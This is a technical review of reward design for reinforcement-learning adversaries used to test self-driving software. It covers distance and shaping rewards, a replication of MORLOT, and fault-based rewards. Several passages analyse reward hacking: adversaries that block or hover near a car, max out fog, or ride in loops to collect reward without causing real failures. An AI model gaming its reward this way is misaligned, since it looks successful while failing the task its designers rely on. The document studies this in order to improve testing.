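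The experiments tested nine formulas on a simulated automatic transmission, where the adversary controls the throttle and brake. Each method had 20 attempts per formula, with up to 200 simulations per attempt. On five formulas, the reinforcement learners needed significantly fewer simulations than two standard optimisation methods, simulated annealing and the cross-entropy method. On a formula expressing a simple speed limit, the better learner succeeded in all 20 attempts, with a median of 63 simulations, while neither optimiser succeeded in any.

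The cross-entropy method was significantly better on one formula, which requires the transmission to stay in first gear for about a second after shifting into it. Akazaki and colleagues suggest that learning is less effective there because the formula contains only discrete variables. A gear is either engaged or not, so the margin doesn't shrink gradually as the adversary approaches a violation.

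### When staying close pays better than colliding

A reward for being near the car at every step can make a near miss worth more than a collision. Suppose the pedestrian starts 15 metres from the car, the adversary earns $1/d$ per step, where $d$ is the distance between them in metres, and a collision ends the episode with a bonus of 20. If the gap closes by 1.5 metres per step, the collision comes at step 10. The adversary earns about 2 on the way and 20 at the end, or about 22 in total.

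Now suppose the pedestrian stops 2 metres in front of the car and stays there for 100 steps. The car correctly waits. The adversary earns 0.5 per step, for a total of 50, plus about 1 for the approach. An adversary that maximises this reward will learn to block the car. This is reward hacking, because the adversary scores well on the stated reward without doing what the tester wanted.

The same can happen with the other rewards given at every step. Under AVASTRA's scheme, a steady collision probability of 0.5 earns 0.5 per step. With the exponential reward, 100 steps at a margin of 0.1 return −9.5, while 99 steps at a margin of 5 and a single violation by 2 return −92, so the episode without a violation scores higher. Time to collision is more resistant, because a pedestrian who stands still in front of a stationary car is not closing the gap. In *DeepQTest*, the adversary would receive −1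 per step for this, although it could still collect rewards by repeatedly approaching and retreating.

In *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) deliberately reward obstruction. Before weighting, their adversary, another car, receives 1 for every step in which the tested car is almost stationary and 0.8 for every step in which it blocks that car's path from within 15 metres. It is penalised for coming dangerously close. A collision brings a one-time reward of 1, and only at the higher intensity settings. This suits their aim of exposing poor decisions under pressure rather than causing crashes, but it would be a bad reward for a tester looking for collisions.

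A much larger collision bonus would rank the two outcomes in the example correctly, but it would not help the adversary find its first collision. With a bonus of 1,000, the collision returns 1,002, compared with 51 for standing in front of the car. Among collisions, the reward still favours those that follow a long spell nearby. The adversary learns only from episodes it has experienced, so until it hits the car, its estimates and updates are the same with a bonus of 20 as with a bonus of 20 million. Meanwhile, it receives 0.5 per step for standing still, and the more it learns to do that, the less likely it is to collide with the car by chance.

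### Shaping that preserves the best policy

This problem is older than adversarial testing. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm described a program that was learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. It received an extra reward that seemed reasonable and was meant to help it learn, but it learned to ride in a loop and collect that reward repeatedly. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the intuition behind the remedy, which is that the extra rewards around any loop should add up to zero when there is no discounting.

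Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a theorem. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi(s)$, which can be any function of the state, and adds the following reward to each move from a state $s$ to the next state $s'$:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The learner gains reward when it moves to a state with higher potential and loses the same amount when it moves back. By the theorem, a policy that is optimal with this extra reward is also optimal without it. According to *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, any other form of extra reward may lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the problem.

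For an episode of $N$ steps, the proof is a short sum in which the intermediate potentials cancel:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \gamma^i \left[ \gamma \Phi(s_{i+1}) - \Phi(s_i) \right] = \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The adversary can influence $\Phi(s_N)$, the potential of the state in which the episode ends, but not $\Phi(s_0)$, because the starting state is fixed before it acts. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows how this can break the guarantee. In its example, a learner chooses between an end state with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and another with no reward and a potential of 1,000. Whenever $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.1, shaping makes the state with no reward look better. Grześ's solution is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including when it runs out of time. The extra reward then adds $-\Phi(s_0)$ to every episode from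 the same start, so it does not change how those episodes rank.

For the crossing, let $\Phi$ be minus the distance in metres and let $\gamma = 1$. The adversary then earns 1 for each metre the distance shrinks and loses 1 for each metre it grows. At the last step the potential becomes zero, so the adversary also earns 1 for each metre that remains. The table compares three episodes that start 15 metres from the car.

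| Episode | Return with $1/d$ per step and bonus | Reward for closing the gap | Payout at the last step | Shaping total | Return with shaping and bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision at step 10 | 22 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 35 |
| Stands 2 m away for 100 steps | 51 | 13 | 2 | 15 | 15 |
| Walks off to 40 m over 100 steps | 4 | −25 | 40 | 15 | 15 |

The shaping rewards add up to 15 in every case. Standing in front of the car earns nothing at each step, and the collision has a higher total reward by exactly its bonus.

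However, the guarantee also means that over a whole episode the adversary earns no more for a near miss than for walking away, although the hint was added to make it prefer near misses. The hint still helps learners that update their estimates after each step, such as Q-learning, because a step towards the car earns a reward at once. It does not help methods that judge their choices only by complete returns, such as the tree search in the aircraft experiments, because shaping would have added the same constant to every option being compared.

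The end-of-episode miss distance keeps the preference. By the sum above, it is equivalent, up to a constant that depends only on the starting distance, to potential-based shaping with $\Phi = -\beta d$ where the tester does not reset the potential to zero when time runs out. This breaks Grześ's rule and changes the ranking of safe episodes, as the tester intended. The ranking of failures does not change, because the distance at a collision is zero.

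Like the basic reward, a reward with a distance penalty can mislead an adversary that does not control all the randomness in the simulator. Take $\alpha = 10$ and $\beta = 1$ again, and ignore the likelihood term. A policy that always misses the car by half a metre returns −10.5. A policy that hits the car half the time and otherwise misses by 20 metres returns −15 on average, so the first policy scores higher even though it never causes a failure. Without the distance penalty, the returns would be −10 and −5, and the second policy would score higher.

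### Why testers use distance anyway

Distance takes almost no computation, since the simulator already tracks where everything is. It applies to pedestrians, cars, aircraft and ships without much adjustment. Every collision ends at a distance of zero, so an adversary that keeps reducing the miss distance is at least moving towards a collision. Koren and colleagues observe that the distance reward makes the adversary move the pedestrian towards the car early in training, which can speed up training significantly.

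*Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) notes that potentials based on the distance to a goal also greatly improved training efficiency in grid worlds, simple test problems in which a learner moves between squares, but that they suit only simple goal-reaching tasks. Distance probably works well for steering a pedestrian into an approaching car because that is close to a simple goal-reaching task, but many other failures are not.

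### Failures that distance cannot rank

A car can commit a serious violation by running a red light at an empty junction, so the distance between road users doesn't measure how close it came to doing this. A tester could write the traffic rule as a formula and use its robustness as the reward, but the colour of a light is discrete, like a gear, and may provide the learner with just as little guidance.

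A distance reward steers the search away from needless braking. Guo and colleagues count it as a fault when the tested car slows down even though the other vehicle has yielded or left a safe gap. This fault is clearest when nothing is near the car, but a distance reward brings the adversary closer until the braking is justified. The jerk reward would do better because it rewards abrupt braking at any distance.

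Some crashes involve a third vehicle. For example, an adversary might cut in ahead of a van and make it brake, and the tested car might then hit the van when the adversary is 40 metres up the road. If the reward measures only the adversary's distance from the tested car, this crash scores lower than a harmless close pass. Lu and colleagues partly avoid the problem by measuring the car's distance to all obstacles. The case study in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for Benchmarking Collision Avoidance Mechanisms in Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) tested two driving programs against adversaries trained for direct collisions. It found one program more resilient, but this result covers only crashes with the adversary itself.

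Finally, some failures require the adversary to move away first. A pedestrian who steps back onto the kerb may lead the car to speed up, and can then step out when it is too late for the car to stop. A reward of $1/d$ per step gives the adversary less reward while it retreats. Potential-based shaping also lowers the reward during the retreat and makes up for it only later. The end-of-episode miss distance does not depend on the retreat, but it penalises every attempt in which the pedestrian steps back and does not return in time, which early in training is nearly all of them. The adversary may therefore stop retreating before it discovers that retreating can lead to a failure. A later replication measured a case in which a distance reward misdirected the search, and Koren and Kochenderfer have run searches with the distance term switched off.

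## A replication test of the distance reward

MORLOT tests self-driving software against several requirements at once. At every step, its adversary receives the inverse of a distance as its reward. Ul Haq, Shin and Briand (2022), in *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems*, reported that MORLOT exposed more kinds of failure than random testing did. Another team later reran the experiment, counted collisions the same way for both methods, and found no significant difference. They then replaced the learning algorithm but kept the reward. On one route, the new adversary got closer to the car under test than random testing did but caused fewer collisions.

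### How MORLOT chooses its actions

The system under test was TransFuser, a neural network that turns camera images and laser-scanner readings into steering, throttle and brake commands. At the time it ranked highest among the publicly available systems on the leaderboard for CARLA, a realistic driving simulator. TransFuser drove three routes: a straight road, a left turn and a right turn. Each route also had a pedestrian and a lead car, which started 10 metres ahead of the tested car. The researchers checked six requirements:

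- The car stays in its lane.
- It does not collide with another vehicle.
- It does not collide with a pedestrian.
- It does not collide with a fixed object, such as a traffic sign.
- It reaches its destination in time.
- It obeys traffic lights.

At every simulator step the adversary picks one of 17 actions. Four of them adjust the lead car's throttle or steering, six change the rain, fog or sunlight, six change the pedestrian's speed or direction, and one does nothing. The changes are small so that the scenarios stay physically possible. For example, a steering action moves the steering by 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1.

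MORLOT uses the original form of Q-learning, which stores its estimates in a table with a row for each state and a column for each action. There is a separate table for each requirement. For the three kinds of collision, the reward at each step is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1/d & \text{if } d > 0 \\ 1{,}000{,}000 & \text{when a violation occurs} \end{cases}$$

where $d$ is the distance between the tested car and the other object, on a scale from 0 to 1. For lane-keeping and for reaching the destination, the adversary wants the distance to be large, so the formula uses $1-d$ in place of $d$. Running a red light involves no distance, and the reward for it is zero until the car does so.

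Before each action, MORLOT selects the requirement, among those not yet violated, that earned the highest reward at the previous step, and takes the best action from that requirement's table. If the lead car is 10 metres from the tested car and the pedestrian is 20 metres away, it uses the table for vehicle collisions. MORLOT therefore uses distance both to reward actions and to select which failure to pursue.

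### A setting that hid collisions

Ul Haq and colleagues ran each method 10 times on each route, for four hours per run. Each simulation took about five minutes, so a run had time for roughly 48. MORLOT caused a vehicle collision in all 10 runs on the straight road, all 10 on the left turn and 2 on the right turn. Random testing, which picks among the same 17 actions, caused none in 30 runs. MORLOT also violated significantly more of the six requirements on every route. The researchers attributed this to MORLOT's ability to observe the effect of each change before choosing the next one.

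Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeated the comparison using the original code, the same routes and the same four-hour budget. They ran each method 20 times per route. While reading the code, they found a setting named "RL" that was missing from the instructions and that determines how the program detects violations.

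CARLA's sensors register a collision when the boxes around two objects intersect, and the program writes these collisions to a file that MORLOT reads after every step. With the setting on, random testing cannot use this file properly and relies instead on the distance between the two objects' centres. The program counts a collision only if that distance falls to zero. Two cars can crash while their centres are still some way apart, so most of random testing's collisions went uncounted. With the setting off, random testing uses the sensors too.

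The setting was on by default. Giamattei and colleagues ran random testing with it on and with it off, and the table gives the average number of violations per run.

| Route | Violations | MORLOT | Random, using sensors | Random, default setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | All requirements | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| | Vehicle collisions | 1.40 | 1.50 | 0 |
| Left turn | All requirements | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
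| | Vehicle collisions | 9.60 | 9.20 | 0 |
| Right turn | All requirements | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |
| | Vehicle collisions | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0 |

With equal counting, the two methods did not differ significantly on any route in how many requirements they violated or how quickly. Twenty runs are enough to detect an advantage as large as the original experiment reported, though not necessarily a small one. Random testing with the default setting reproduced the original results, including the absence of vehicle collisions. The default setting therefore almost certainly caused MORLOT's apparent lead.

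Undercounting may have affected other results in the original paper as well. Ul Haq and colleagues also compared MORLOT with two evolutionary search methods, MOSA and FITEST, and recorded no vehicle collisions for either. They suggested that the space of possible scenarios was too large for these methods to search in four hours. Undercounting would also explain the zeros, but Giamattei and colleagues did not rerun these two methods. Ul Haq and colleagues have since described the setting in their code's instructions, but do not appear to have published a reply.

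### Why MORLOT did no better than chance

Q-learning with a table works only if the adversary returns to earlier states, because trying an action in a state updates only the entry for that pair. Ul Haq and colleagues describe dividing the road into a 10-by-10 grid and rounding speeds to one decimal place, so that similar situations would share a row. According to Giamattei and colleagues, however, the code joins the unrounded values of 19 variables into a single string and treats every new string as a new state, so a difference in the last decimal place of one car's speed adds another row.

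They tracked the size of the table in three extra runs on each route and found that it grew almost in proportion to the number of steps. The adversary was hardly ever in the same state twice, so it had almost no experience to use when choosing an action. Rounding the variables might not have solved the problem. Even with only ten possible values for each of the 19 variables, there are $10^{19}$ combinations, while 48 simulations of at most 2,500 steps each provide no more than 120,000 steps.

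The rewards were also flawed. The reward for keeping the car from its destination starts high and falls as the car drives, almost regardless of what the adversary does, so it provides little information about which actions delay the car. The reward for running a red light is sparse.

The rule for choosing a table also wasted effort. MORLOT usually violated the easier requirements early, such as those on vehicle and pedestrian collisions on the straight road. It then spent the rest of its budget on collisions with fixed objects, which had the next-highest average reward, at 6.8 per step, compared with 1.7 for leaving the lane and 0.8 for missing the destination. Neither team recorded a collision with a fixed object in any run. The tested car was near enough to such objects to give the adversary a high reward but almost never in danger of hitting them.

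These faults probably mattered less than the table's size. If every table is nearly empty, it makes little difference which one the adversary uses. Giamattei and colleagues later ran the same Q-learner on vehicle collisions alone, which removed the competition between requirements. The Q-learner still did no better than random testing, and it chose all 17 actions about equally often.

### A network in place of the table

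For that later experiment, the team also trained a deep Q-network, which replaces the table with a neural network. The network takes the 19 numbers as input and estimates the return for each action, so what it learns in one state carries over to similar ones. The researchers kept the inverse-distance reward and the reward of one million for a collision. An episode now ended when the tested car hit the lead car or overtook it. They again ran each method 20 times on each route, for four hours per run.

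The network caused about twice as many collisions as random testing on the straight road and the right turn, and both differences were significant. On the straight road, it also caused its first collision about an hour earlier on average. On the left turn, it caused significantly fewer collisions than random testing. Random testing averaged about eleven collisions per run there, compared with about one on the straight road and fewer than one on the right turn.

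The researchers also recorded the average distance between the two cars. If distance were a good guide to collisions, the network should have caused more collisions wherever it reduced the distance.

| Route | Distance over time, with the network | Collisions compared with random testing |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | About the same as random testing | About twice as many |
| Left turn | Decreased | Fewer |
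| Right turn | Decreased | About twice as many |

Only the right turn fits that expectation. On the straight road, the network caused more collisions without bringing the cars closer on average. Giamattei and colleagues think the large reward for a collision may explain this.

### Why the left turn was different

Most of the collisions on all three routes happened because TransFuser failed to avoid a lead car that had stopped partly in its lane. Sometimes the adversary braked the lead car to a halt in that position. More often the lead car hit an obstacle at the roadside and came to rest with its tail in the lane.

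The network learned to get closer to the tested car by steering the lead car back towards it. On the straight road and the right turn, this steering took the lead car into obstacles on the right, and TransFuser then hit the lead car. The right-turn route begins with a long straight stretch, and all the collisions on that route happened before the turn. The distance reward therefore led to collisions on these routes partly because of where the obstacles were.

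On the left-turn route, the bend comes soon after the start, and the first obstacle is directly ahead of where the lead car starts. A lead car that fails to turn hits this obstacle and blocks the lane. The network usually steered the lead car away from the obstacle. The two cars ended up closer together, but the lead car rarely blocked the lane.

Under random testing, the lead car tends to drive almost straight on into the obstacle, as this route requires. Only 2 of the 17 actions affect the steering, and they cancel each other out. In 100 random steps, about 12 actions affect the steering, and their net effect is typically around 0.03 on the scale from −1 to 1. An adversary that steered right at all 100 steps would reach the end of the scale.

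On the left turn, the network earned a lower average reward than random testing, which collected the million for a collision more often, so its behaviour was not reward hacking in the strict sense. For the first 50 minutes, while the network was still choosing many of its actions at random, it produced collisions at about the same rate as random testing. At that rate it would have experienced about two per run before it began to rely mainly on its own estimates, so the problem was not a lack of early successes.

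Discounting offers a better explanation. The researchers set the discount factor to 0.9 and let the adversary act at every simulator step. A reward of 1,000,000 that lies 100 steps ahead is then worth only

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.9^{100} \approx 27$$

MORLOT's average reward for closeness to the lead car was about 12 per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, continuing to receive that reward has a value of $12/(1-0.9) = 120$. This exceeds the discounted value of any collision more than about 86 steps away, even though the collision reward is a million. The small actions make this worse, because the adversary needs many of them to change the lead car's path.

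The network's limited memory may have added to the problem. The network learned from only its latest 2,000 steps, whereas the original experiment allowed up to 2,500 steps in a single simulation. A collision takes up one step and drops out of memory after another 2,000.

Giamattei and colleagues conclude that inverse distance does not always guide the adversary towards collisions, and their measurements support this. But they never ran the network without the distance term, so it is unclear how much that term contributed to the failure on the left turn. On this route the network also favoured actions that control the pedestrian, which suggests that it had not learned the task well in other respects.

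### Pedestrians and lane-keeping

The team then trained the network on two other requirements, one at a time, with the corresponding distance as the reward. Together with the vehicle collision results, this gives nine comparisons with random testing.

| Requirement | Straight | Left turn | Right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vehicle collision | Network better | Random better | Network better |
| No pedestrian collision | Random better | No significant difference | Random better |
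| Stay in lane | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The network was significantly better in two cases and significantly worse in three. This result is weaker than the claim in the paper's abstract that the new agent outperforms random search. According to Giamattei and colleagues, the network does best where random testing rarely finds a failure. That would be encouraging, since testers most need a better method for finding these failures.

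The evidence for the pattern is suggestive at best. For pedestrian collisions on the left turn, where random testing did poorly, the network found more collisions and found its first about 80 minutes sooner, but the difference in the number of collisions just missed significance ($p = 0.0505$). The researchers calculate that they would have needed about 140 runs to settle the question. The network made TransFuser leave its lane in 3 of 20 runs on the straight road, compared with 1 for random testing, and in 2 compared with 0 on the right turn, but differences between counts this small could easily be due to chance.

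All nine comparisons also involve the first version of TransFuser, the same three routes and the same kind of reward. The results for vehicle collisions depend heavily on one weakness in that system. With software that could steer around a half-blocked lane, both methods would have to find other failures, and either might perform better. Counting collisions also gives a method full credit each time it finds the same weakness.

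The team suggests several changes that it did not test. The adversary could observe positions relative to the tested car, so that similar situations on different stretches of road look alike. It could also hold each action for several steps, or choose whole manoeuvres such as changing lane. Either of these two changes would reduce the loss from discounting by shortening the delay between a decision and its effect. The team also proposes replacing inverse distance with the probability of a collision, as DeepCollision does.

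### What makes a random baseline fair

A fair comparison requires at least equal counting. The left turn shows that the set of actions matters too. A lead car that chooses at random among 17 small adjustments drives nearly straight, while one that chose at random among lane changes and emergency stops would drive very differently. The claim that an adversary finds twice as many collisions as random testing therefore holds only for a particular set of actions and a particular road.

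Some evaluations have no random baseline. MDPFuzz is a tool that looks for failures in learned decision-making programs and favours test cases unlike those it has already tried. Pang and colleagues tested it by comparing it with a version that lacked this preference. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025) added random testing to the comparison and extended it from four test problems to seven. The replicators also wrote their own version of the tool and varied the parameters of its preference for novelty, which the original evaluation had not varied.

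Learned adversaries did better in a more recent driving experiment. *Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested InterFuser, another neural-network driving system, in CARLA. The set-up has several features recommended in the MORLOT replication. The adversary assigns manoeuvres such as a lane change or emergency braking to two other cars, observes their positions relative to the tested car, and makes only five decisions per episode. When distance is one of its objectives, that part of the reward is 10 for a collision and at most 1 for any other step. An adversary that stays close for all five steps therefore gets at most 5 from this part, less than it would get for one collision.

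In a pilot study by Wu and colleagues, both of their learning methods significantly outperformed random search at violating several requirements at once. They left random search out of the main experiments and put the pilot's figures in an online repository instead of the paper. In the main experiments, each adversary trained for 1,200 episodes before the researchers evaluated it on another 100. A random tester needs no training, so it could use all 1,300 episodes as tests. Comparing results over the last 100 episodes shows whether the adversary has learned anything, but someone with a fixed testing budget needs a comparison over all 1,300. The MORLOT experiments made the stricter kind of comparison, since their four hours included the adversary's learning time.

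## Collisions the system under test could not have avoided

The comparisons with random testing counted all collisions alike, including any that no driver could have prevented. Rewarding an adversary for any collision does not steer it toward the preventable ones. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) simulated two cars approaching a crossing one behind the other while a pedestrian set out from each side. They ran tree search with the usual adaptive stress testing reward, including the distance penalty, to find up to 25 failures. The search found 25, and in every one, the lead car had already stopped well before the crossing and a pedestrian then walked up to it.

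An adversary can easily find such collisions. A stationary car cannot get out of the way, so the pedestrian only has to walk towards it, which the distance penalty already encourages. The share of unavoidable collisions grows as the software improves. If half the collisions an adversary finds are avoidable and engineers fix nine-tenths of those, the unavoidable share rises from 50% to 91%. According to *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), vehicles that are free to break traffic rules can create situations that no car could handle safely, and most methods that search for critical scenarios ignore this.

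Several research groups have therefore tried to reward the adversary only for valid failures, meaning those the system could have avoided according to a stated rule. The choice of rule then determines which failures are rewarded.

### The fog that stopped Apollo

Cho and Behl (2020), in *Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning*, tested Baidu's Apollo software with an adversary that could change the position and speed of one other car, the time of day, and the amount of rain, fog and road wetness at every step. The adversary received a reward of 100 for a collision. At any other step, it received the inverse of the time to collision, calculated with the difference between the cars' speeds as an approximation of the closing speed. It learned to set the fog to its maximum. Apollo stopped because it could no longer read the traffic light,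 and no collision followed.

Adding fog was reward hacking if it raised the adversary's return without making a collision more likely. The reward formula allows this: once Apollo is stationary, the adversary can put the other car 2 metres away at 20 metres per second and receive 10 per step, so ten such steps give as much reward as a collision. The other car could even be driving away, because the formula ignores direction. But Cho and Behl do not report the adversary's return with and without fog. The adversary may have added fog because it increased the reward, or because the policy was poorly trained, since slow image rendering limited how many scenarios they could run. Replaying the same episodes without fog would help to distinguish these explanations.

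The fog showed that Apollo stops when it cannot see the traffic light, which does not in itself violate the safety property of avoiding collisions. Cho and Behl consider this behavior logical but warn that a sudden stop could cause a collision with moving traffic. Their scenario did not test this, because the only other car started on the far side of the junction. Maximum fog is also an extreme condition, and the reward had no likelihood term to discourage it. The case is best treated as a lead for engineers, who could find the fog density at which Apollo loses sight of the lights and check how it behaves with a car behind it.

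In a second experiment the adversary controlled only the other car's speed along a fixed route, and this time it caused a collision. The other car moved out of Apollo's path, waited until Apollo was right behind it, and reversed. Most people would blame the reversing driver. But once the car was out of the way, Apollo had marked it as one to ignore, which may itself be a weakness. The collision count does not show who was at fault, and it does not include the fog.

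### Rewarding the adversary only when the car is at fault

*Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Srinivasan, Paras and Bera, 2025) rewards the adversary according to who crashes: 1 if only the tested car crashes, 0.5 if both cars crash, and −1 if only the adversary does. Ramming the tested car still earns 0.5, so the rule does little to establish fault. *Multi-Agent Vulnerability Discovery for Autonomous Driving with Hazard Arbitration Reward* (2021) penalizes the adversary for aggressive driving, such as a sudden lane change into the tested car.

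Other researchers define fault using Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules associated with the company Mobileye. If every road user followed the rules, there would be no collisions, so a collision can be blamed on whoever broke them. *Generating Socially Acceptable Perturbations for Efficient Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) uses this idea to reward the adversary only when the tested car is responsible.

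Corso, Du and colleagues worked it out in more detail for the pedestrian crossing. For a vehicle travelling at speed $v_1$ behind another at speed $v_2$, the minimum safe distance is

$$d_{\text{safe}} = \max\left(0,\; v_1\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_1 + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_2^2}{2b_{\max}}\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the response time, $a$ is the greatest acceleration allowed during that time, $b_{\min}$ is the least braking expected of the rear vehicle, and $b_{\max}$ is the hardest braking possible for the front one. The first two terms give the distance that the rear vehicle covers before it responds, assuming the worst case in which it is speeding up. The third is its braking distance, and the last subtracts the braking distance of the vehicle in front.

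The researchers set the response time $\rho$ to zero because the simulated software had no built-in delay, and set both braking values to 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity. With these settings, a car travelling at 25 miles per hour needs 9.1 metres to stop for a stationary obstacle. With a response time of half a second, it would need 15.6 metres.

A similar formula gives the safe distance sideways. A situation is dangerous only when both distances are too short, and the car must then respond in whichever direction became unsafe last. If a pedestrian is already too close sideways and the car then comes too close along the road, the car must brake. This makes it possible to label each of the car's time steps proper or improper. Let $f_{\text{imp}}$ be the improper fraction. Corso and colleagues narrowed the set of failures $E$ to

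$$E_{\text{RSS}} = \{\tau \in E : f_{\text{imp}}(\tau) > f_{\text{crit}}\}$$

where $\tau$ is an episode and the tester chooses the threshold $f_{\text{crit}}$. Collisions outside this narrower set no longer count as successes for the adversary.

They also replaced the distance penalty with a term based on $f_{\text{imp}}$, reasoning that a car that responds improperly more often is more likely to crash. The printed reward for an unsuccessful episode is $-\alpha - \beta f_{\text{imp}}$, but the minus sign before $\beta$ is presumably a misprint, because it lowers the adversary's reward when the car behaves worse.

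To compare the two rewards, the researchers trained a policy with each, sampled 1,000 action sequences from each policy, and examined those that ended in a collision. With the ordinary reward, the car was blameless in most collisions, and the pedestrian typically walked into the side of the car as it drove past. With the fault-based reward, the car behaved improperly at some point in every sequence that ended in a collision, and in most of them it did so for more than a quarter of the episode. In a typical case, the pedestrian stepped out in front of the car and it did not stop.

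The shift is large, but the experiment used the same rule for both the reward and the measurement, so it mainly shows that an adversary can learn to satisfy the rule. The car that failed to stop did so because of sensor error, which the adversary controlled. The car as a whole failed, but its driving software may have responded sensibly to false measurements. The rule also cannot label a step improper until a collision is imminent. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety requires caution where visibility is limited, but Corso and colleagues used only its distance rules. Under those rules, a car that approaches a parked van too fast does nothing improper until someone steps out from behind the van.

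The same paper tried a separate reward for failures with dissimilar trajectories, which addresses repetition rather than fault.

### Validity rules in temporal logic

Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, put the fault on the adversary's side of the ledger. They ask whether the adversary behaved acceptably, and if it did, they count the collision as a valid failure of the tested car. Their adversary is a car on a simulated two-lane highway that can change lanes, speed up, slow down or carry on. The rules draw on ISO 34502, an international standard that defines 24 critical highway scenarios. Written in temporal logic, they make a collision invalid if the adversary did any of the following beforehand:

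- cut in ahead of the tested car at less than the safe distance;
- braked in front of it at less than the safe distance;
- accelerated towards it from behind in the same lane.

With $v_f$ for the speed of the following car and $v_l$ for that of the leading car, the safe distance within a lane is

$$d_{\text{safe}} = \frac{v_f^2 - v_l^2}{2b} + v_f\tau_r + d_{\min}$$

The researchers set the braking deceleration $b$ to 5 metres per second squared, the reaction time $\tau_r$ to 0.2 seconds and the minimum distance $d_{\min}$ to 5 metres. If both cars travel at 25 metres per second (56 miles per hour), the safe distance is 10 metres, which the following car covers in 0.4 seconds.

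At each step the adversary receives the distance reward described earlier, the relative shortfall, calculated with this safe distance. A valid collision adds 30. An invalid one subtracts one-fifth of the shortfall, in metres, at the moment the adversary began its unsafe manoeuvre. Cutting in 5 metres too close therefore subtracts only 1, so the large bonus is the adversary's main incentive to cause valid collisions.

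Once the adversary has learned to cause valid failures, a second stage uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters its best candidates, to search over the cars' starting positions, lanes, headings and speeds. For each candidate, the simulator replays the adversary's recorded actions from one of the failures while the tested car responds to the new situation. The adversary no longer reacts during this stage, but the search reaches starting conditions that the adversary never encountered in training.

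### Whether hovering could pay

Because the adversary receives a reward at every step, hovering could again be a problem. The shortfall approaches 1 as the distance approaches zero, and an episode can last 40 steps, so an adversary that stayed extremely close without touching could in theory collect almost 40, more than the bonus of 30.

Discounting changes the comparison in the learning stage. With the discount factor of 0.95 that Humeniuk and colleagues used, 40 steps at nearly 1 are worth at most

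$$\frac{1 - 0.95^{40}}{1 - 0.95} \approx 17.4$$

An immediate valid collision is worth 30, which is more than hovering. One that takes 11 steps to set up is worth $30 \times 0.95^{11} \approx 17.1$, plus whatever the adversary earns on the way, which may be very little because a valid cut-in has to start from a safe distance, where the shortfall is zero. The genetic algorithm uses the undiscounted sum, so the nominal maximum of 40 applies there.

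If $d$ is the distance between the centres of two cars that are each 5 metres long, then at 25 metres per second they touch when the shortfall reaches 0.5. Forty steps of hovering in the same lane would therefore earn at most 20, or 8.7 with discounting, which is less than the nominal 40. These figures come from the printed formula, and Humeniuk and colleagues do not report an adversary that hovered.

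### What the validity reward achieved

The experiments tested two driving programs, both trained by reinforcement learning in the same simple two-dimensional simulator. Each method could run up to 4,000 tests, and Dynasto used 3,000 of them to train the adversary and 1,000 to search over starting conditions. The researchers repeated each experiment at least ten times and counted distinct valid failures.

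A learned adversary with the validity reward did best. A genetic algorithm that evolved fixed sequences of actions came second, ahead of both random actions and an earlier learned adversary, by Doreste and colleagues, that was rewarded for any collision. This ordering suggests that the ability to react helps little if the adversary is rewarded for the wrong goal.

Adding the search over starting conditions increased the number of valid failures by a further 60–70%, according to the paper's summary, although the figure in its detailed results is about 78% for one of the two programs. Some of the extra failures may be variations on ones the adversary had already found. The researchers removed near-duplicates by comparing the cars' relative positions and speeds over the last eight steps before impact, then grouped about 200 remaining failures per program into about 12 failure modes. The full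 method found roughly 50% more modes than the learned adversary alone, so the extra failures were not all repeats.

In these modes, the tested car changed lanes into a vehicle beside it, failed to brake when the car ahead slowed down, or merged so closely in front of another car that the other car hit it from behind. The researchers watched recordings from the groups and judged the failures to be the tested car's fault. They had calibrated the rules on 50 hand-labelled scenarios. These checks matter because, as in the 2019 experiment, the rule that defined the reward also defined success.

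### Solvable scenarios that the tested car fails

A tester can ask whether any driver could have avoided the collision, instead of who was to blame. The most informative scenarios are then those in which the tested car crashes but a better driver would not. In *ScenePilot*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) train an adversary to look for these scenarios using two signals: a learned estimate of the tested car's risk of crashing, and a physical-feasibility score. The score is based on the distances of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, but is calculated with no reaction delay and maximum braking. It also increases with how far the car could move sideways before impact. A negative score is meant to show that neither braking nor steering could prevent the collision.

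The adversary normally learns to raise the risk, but when the feasibility score is below a threshold or about to fall below it, the adversary learns to restore feasibility instead. Ruan and colleagues apply this switch at individual steps because a brief infeasible moment could be lost in an average over a mostly safe episode. They also vary the threshold during training. In some scenarios, collision rates fell from 38% with thresholds between 0 and 0.1 to 7% with thresholds between 0.3 and 0.35, so most of the failures lie close to the assumed physical limit.

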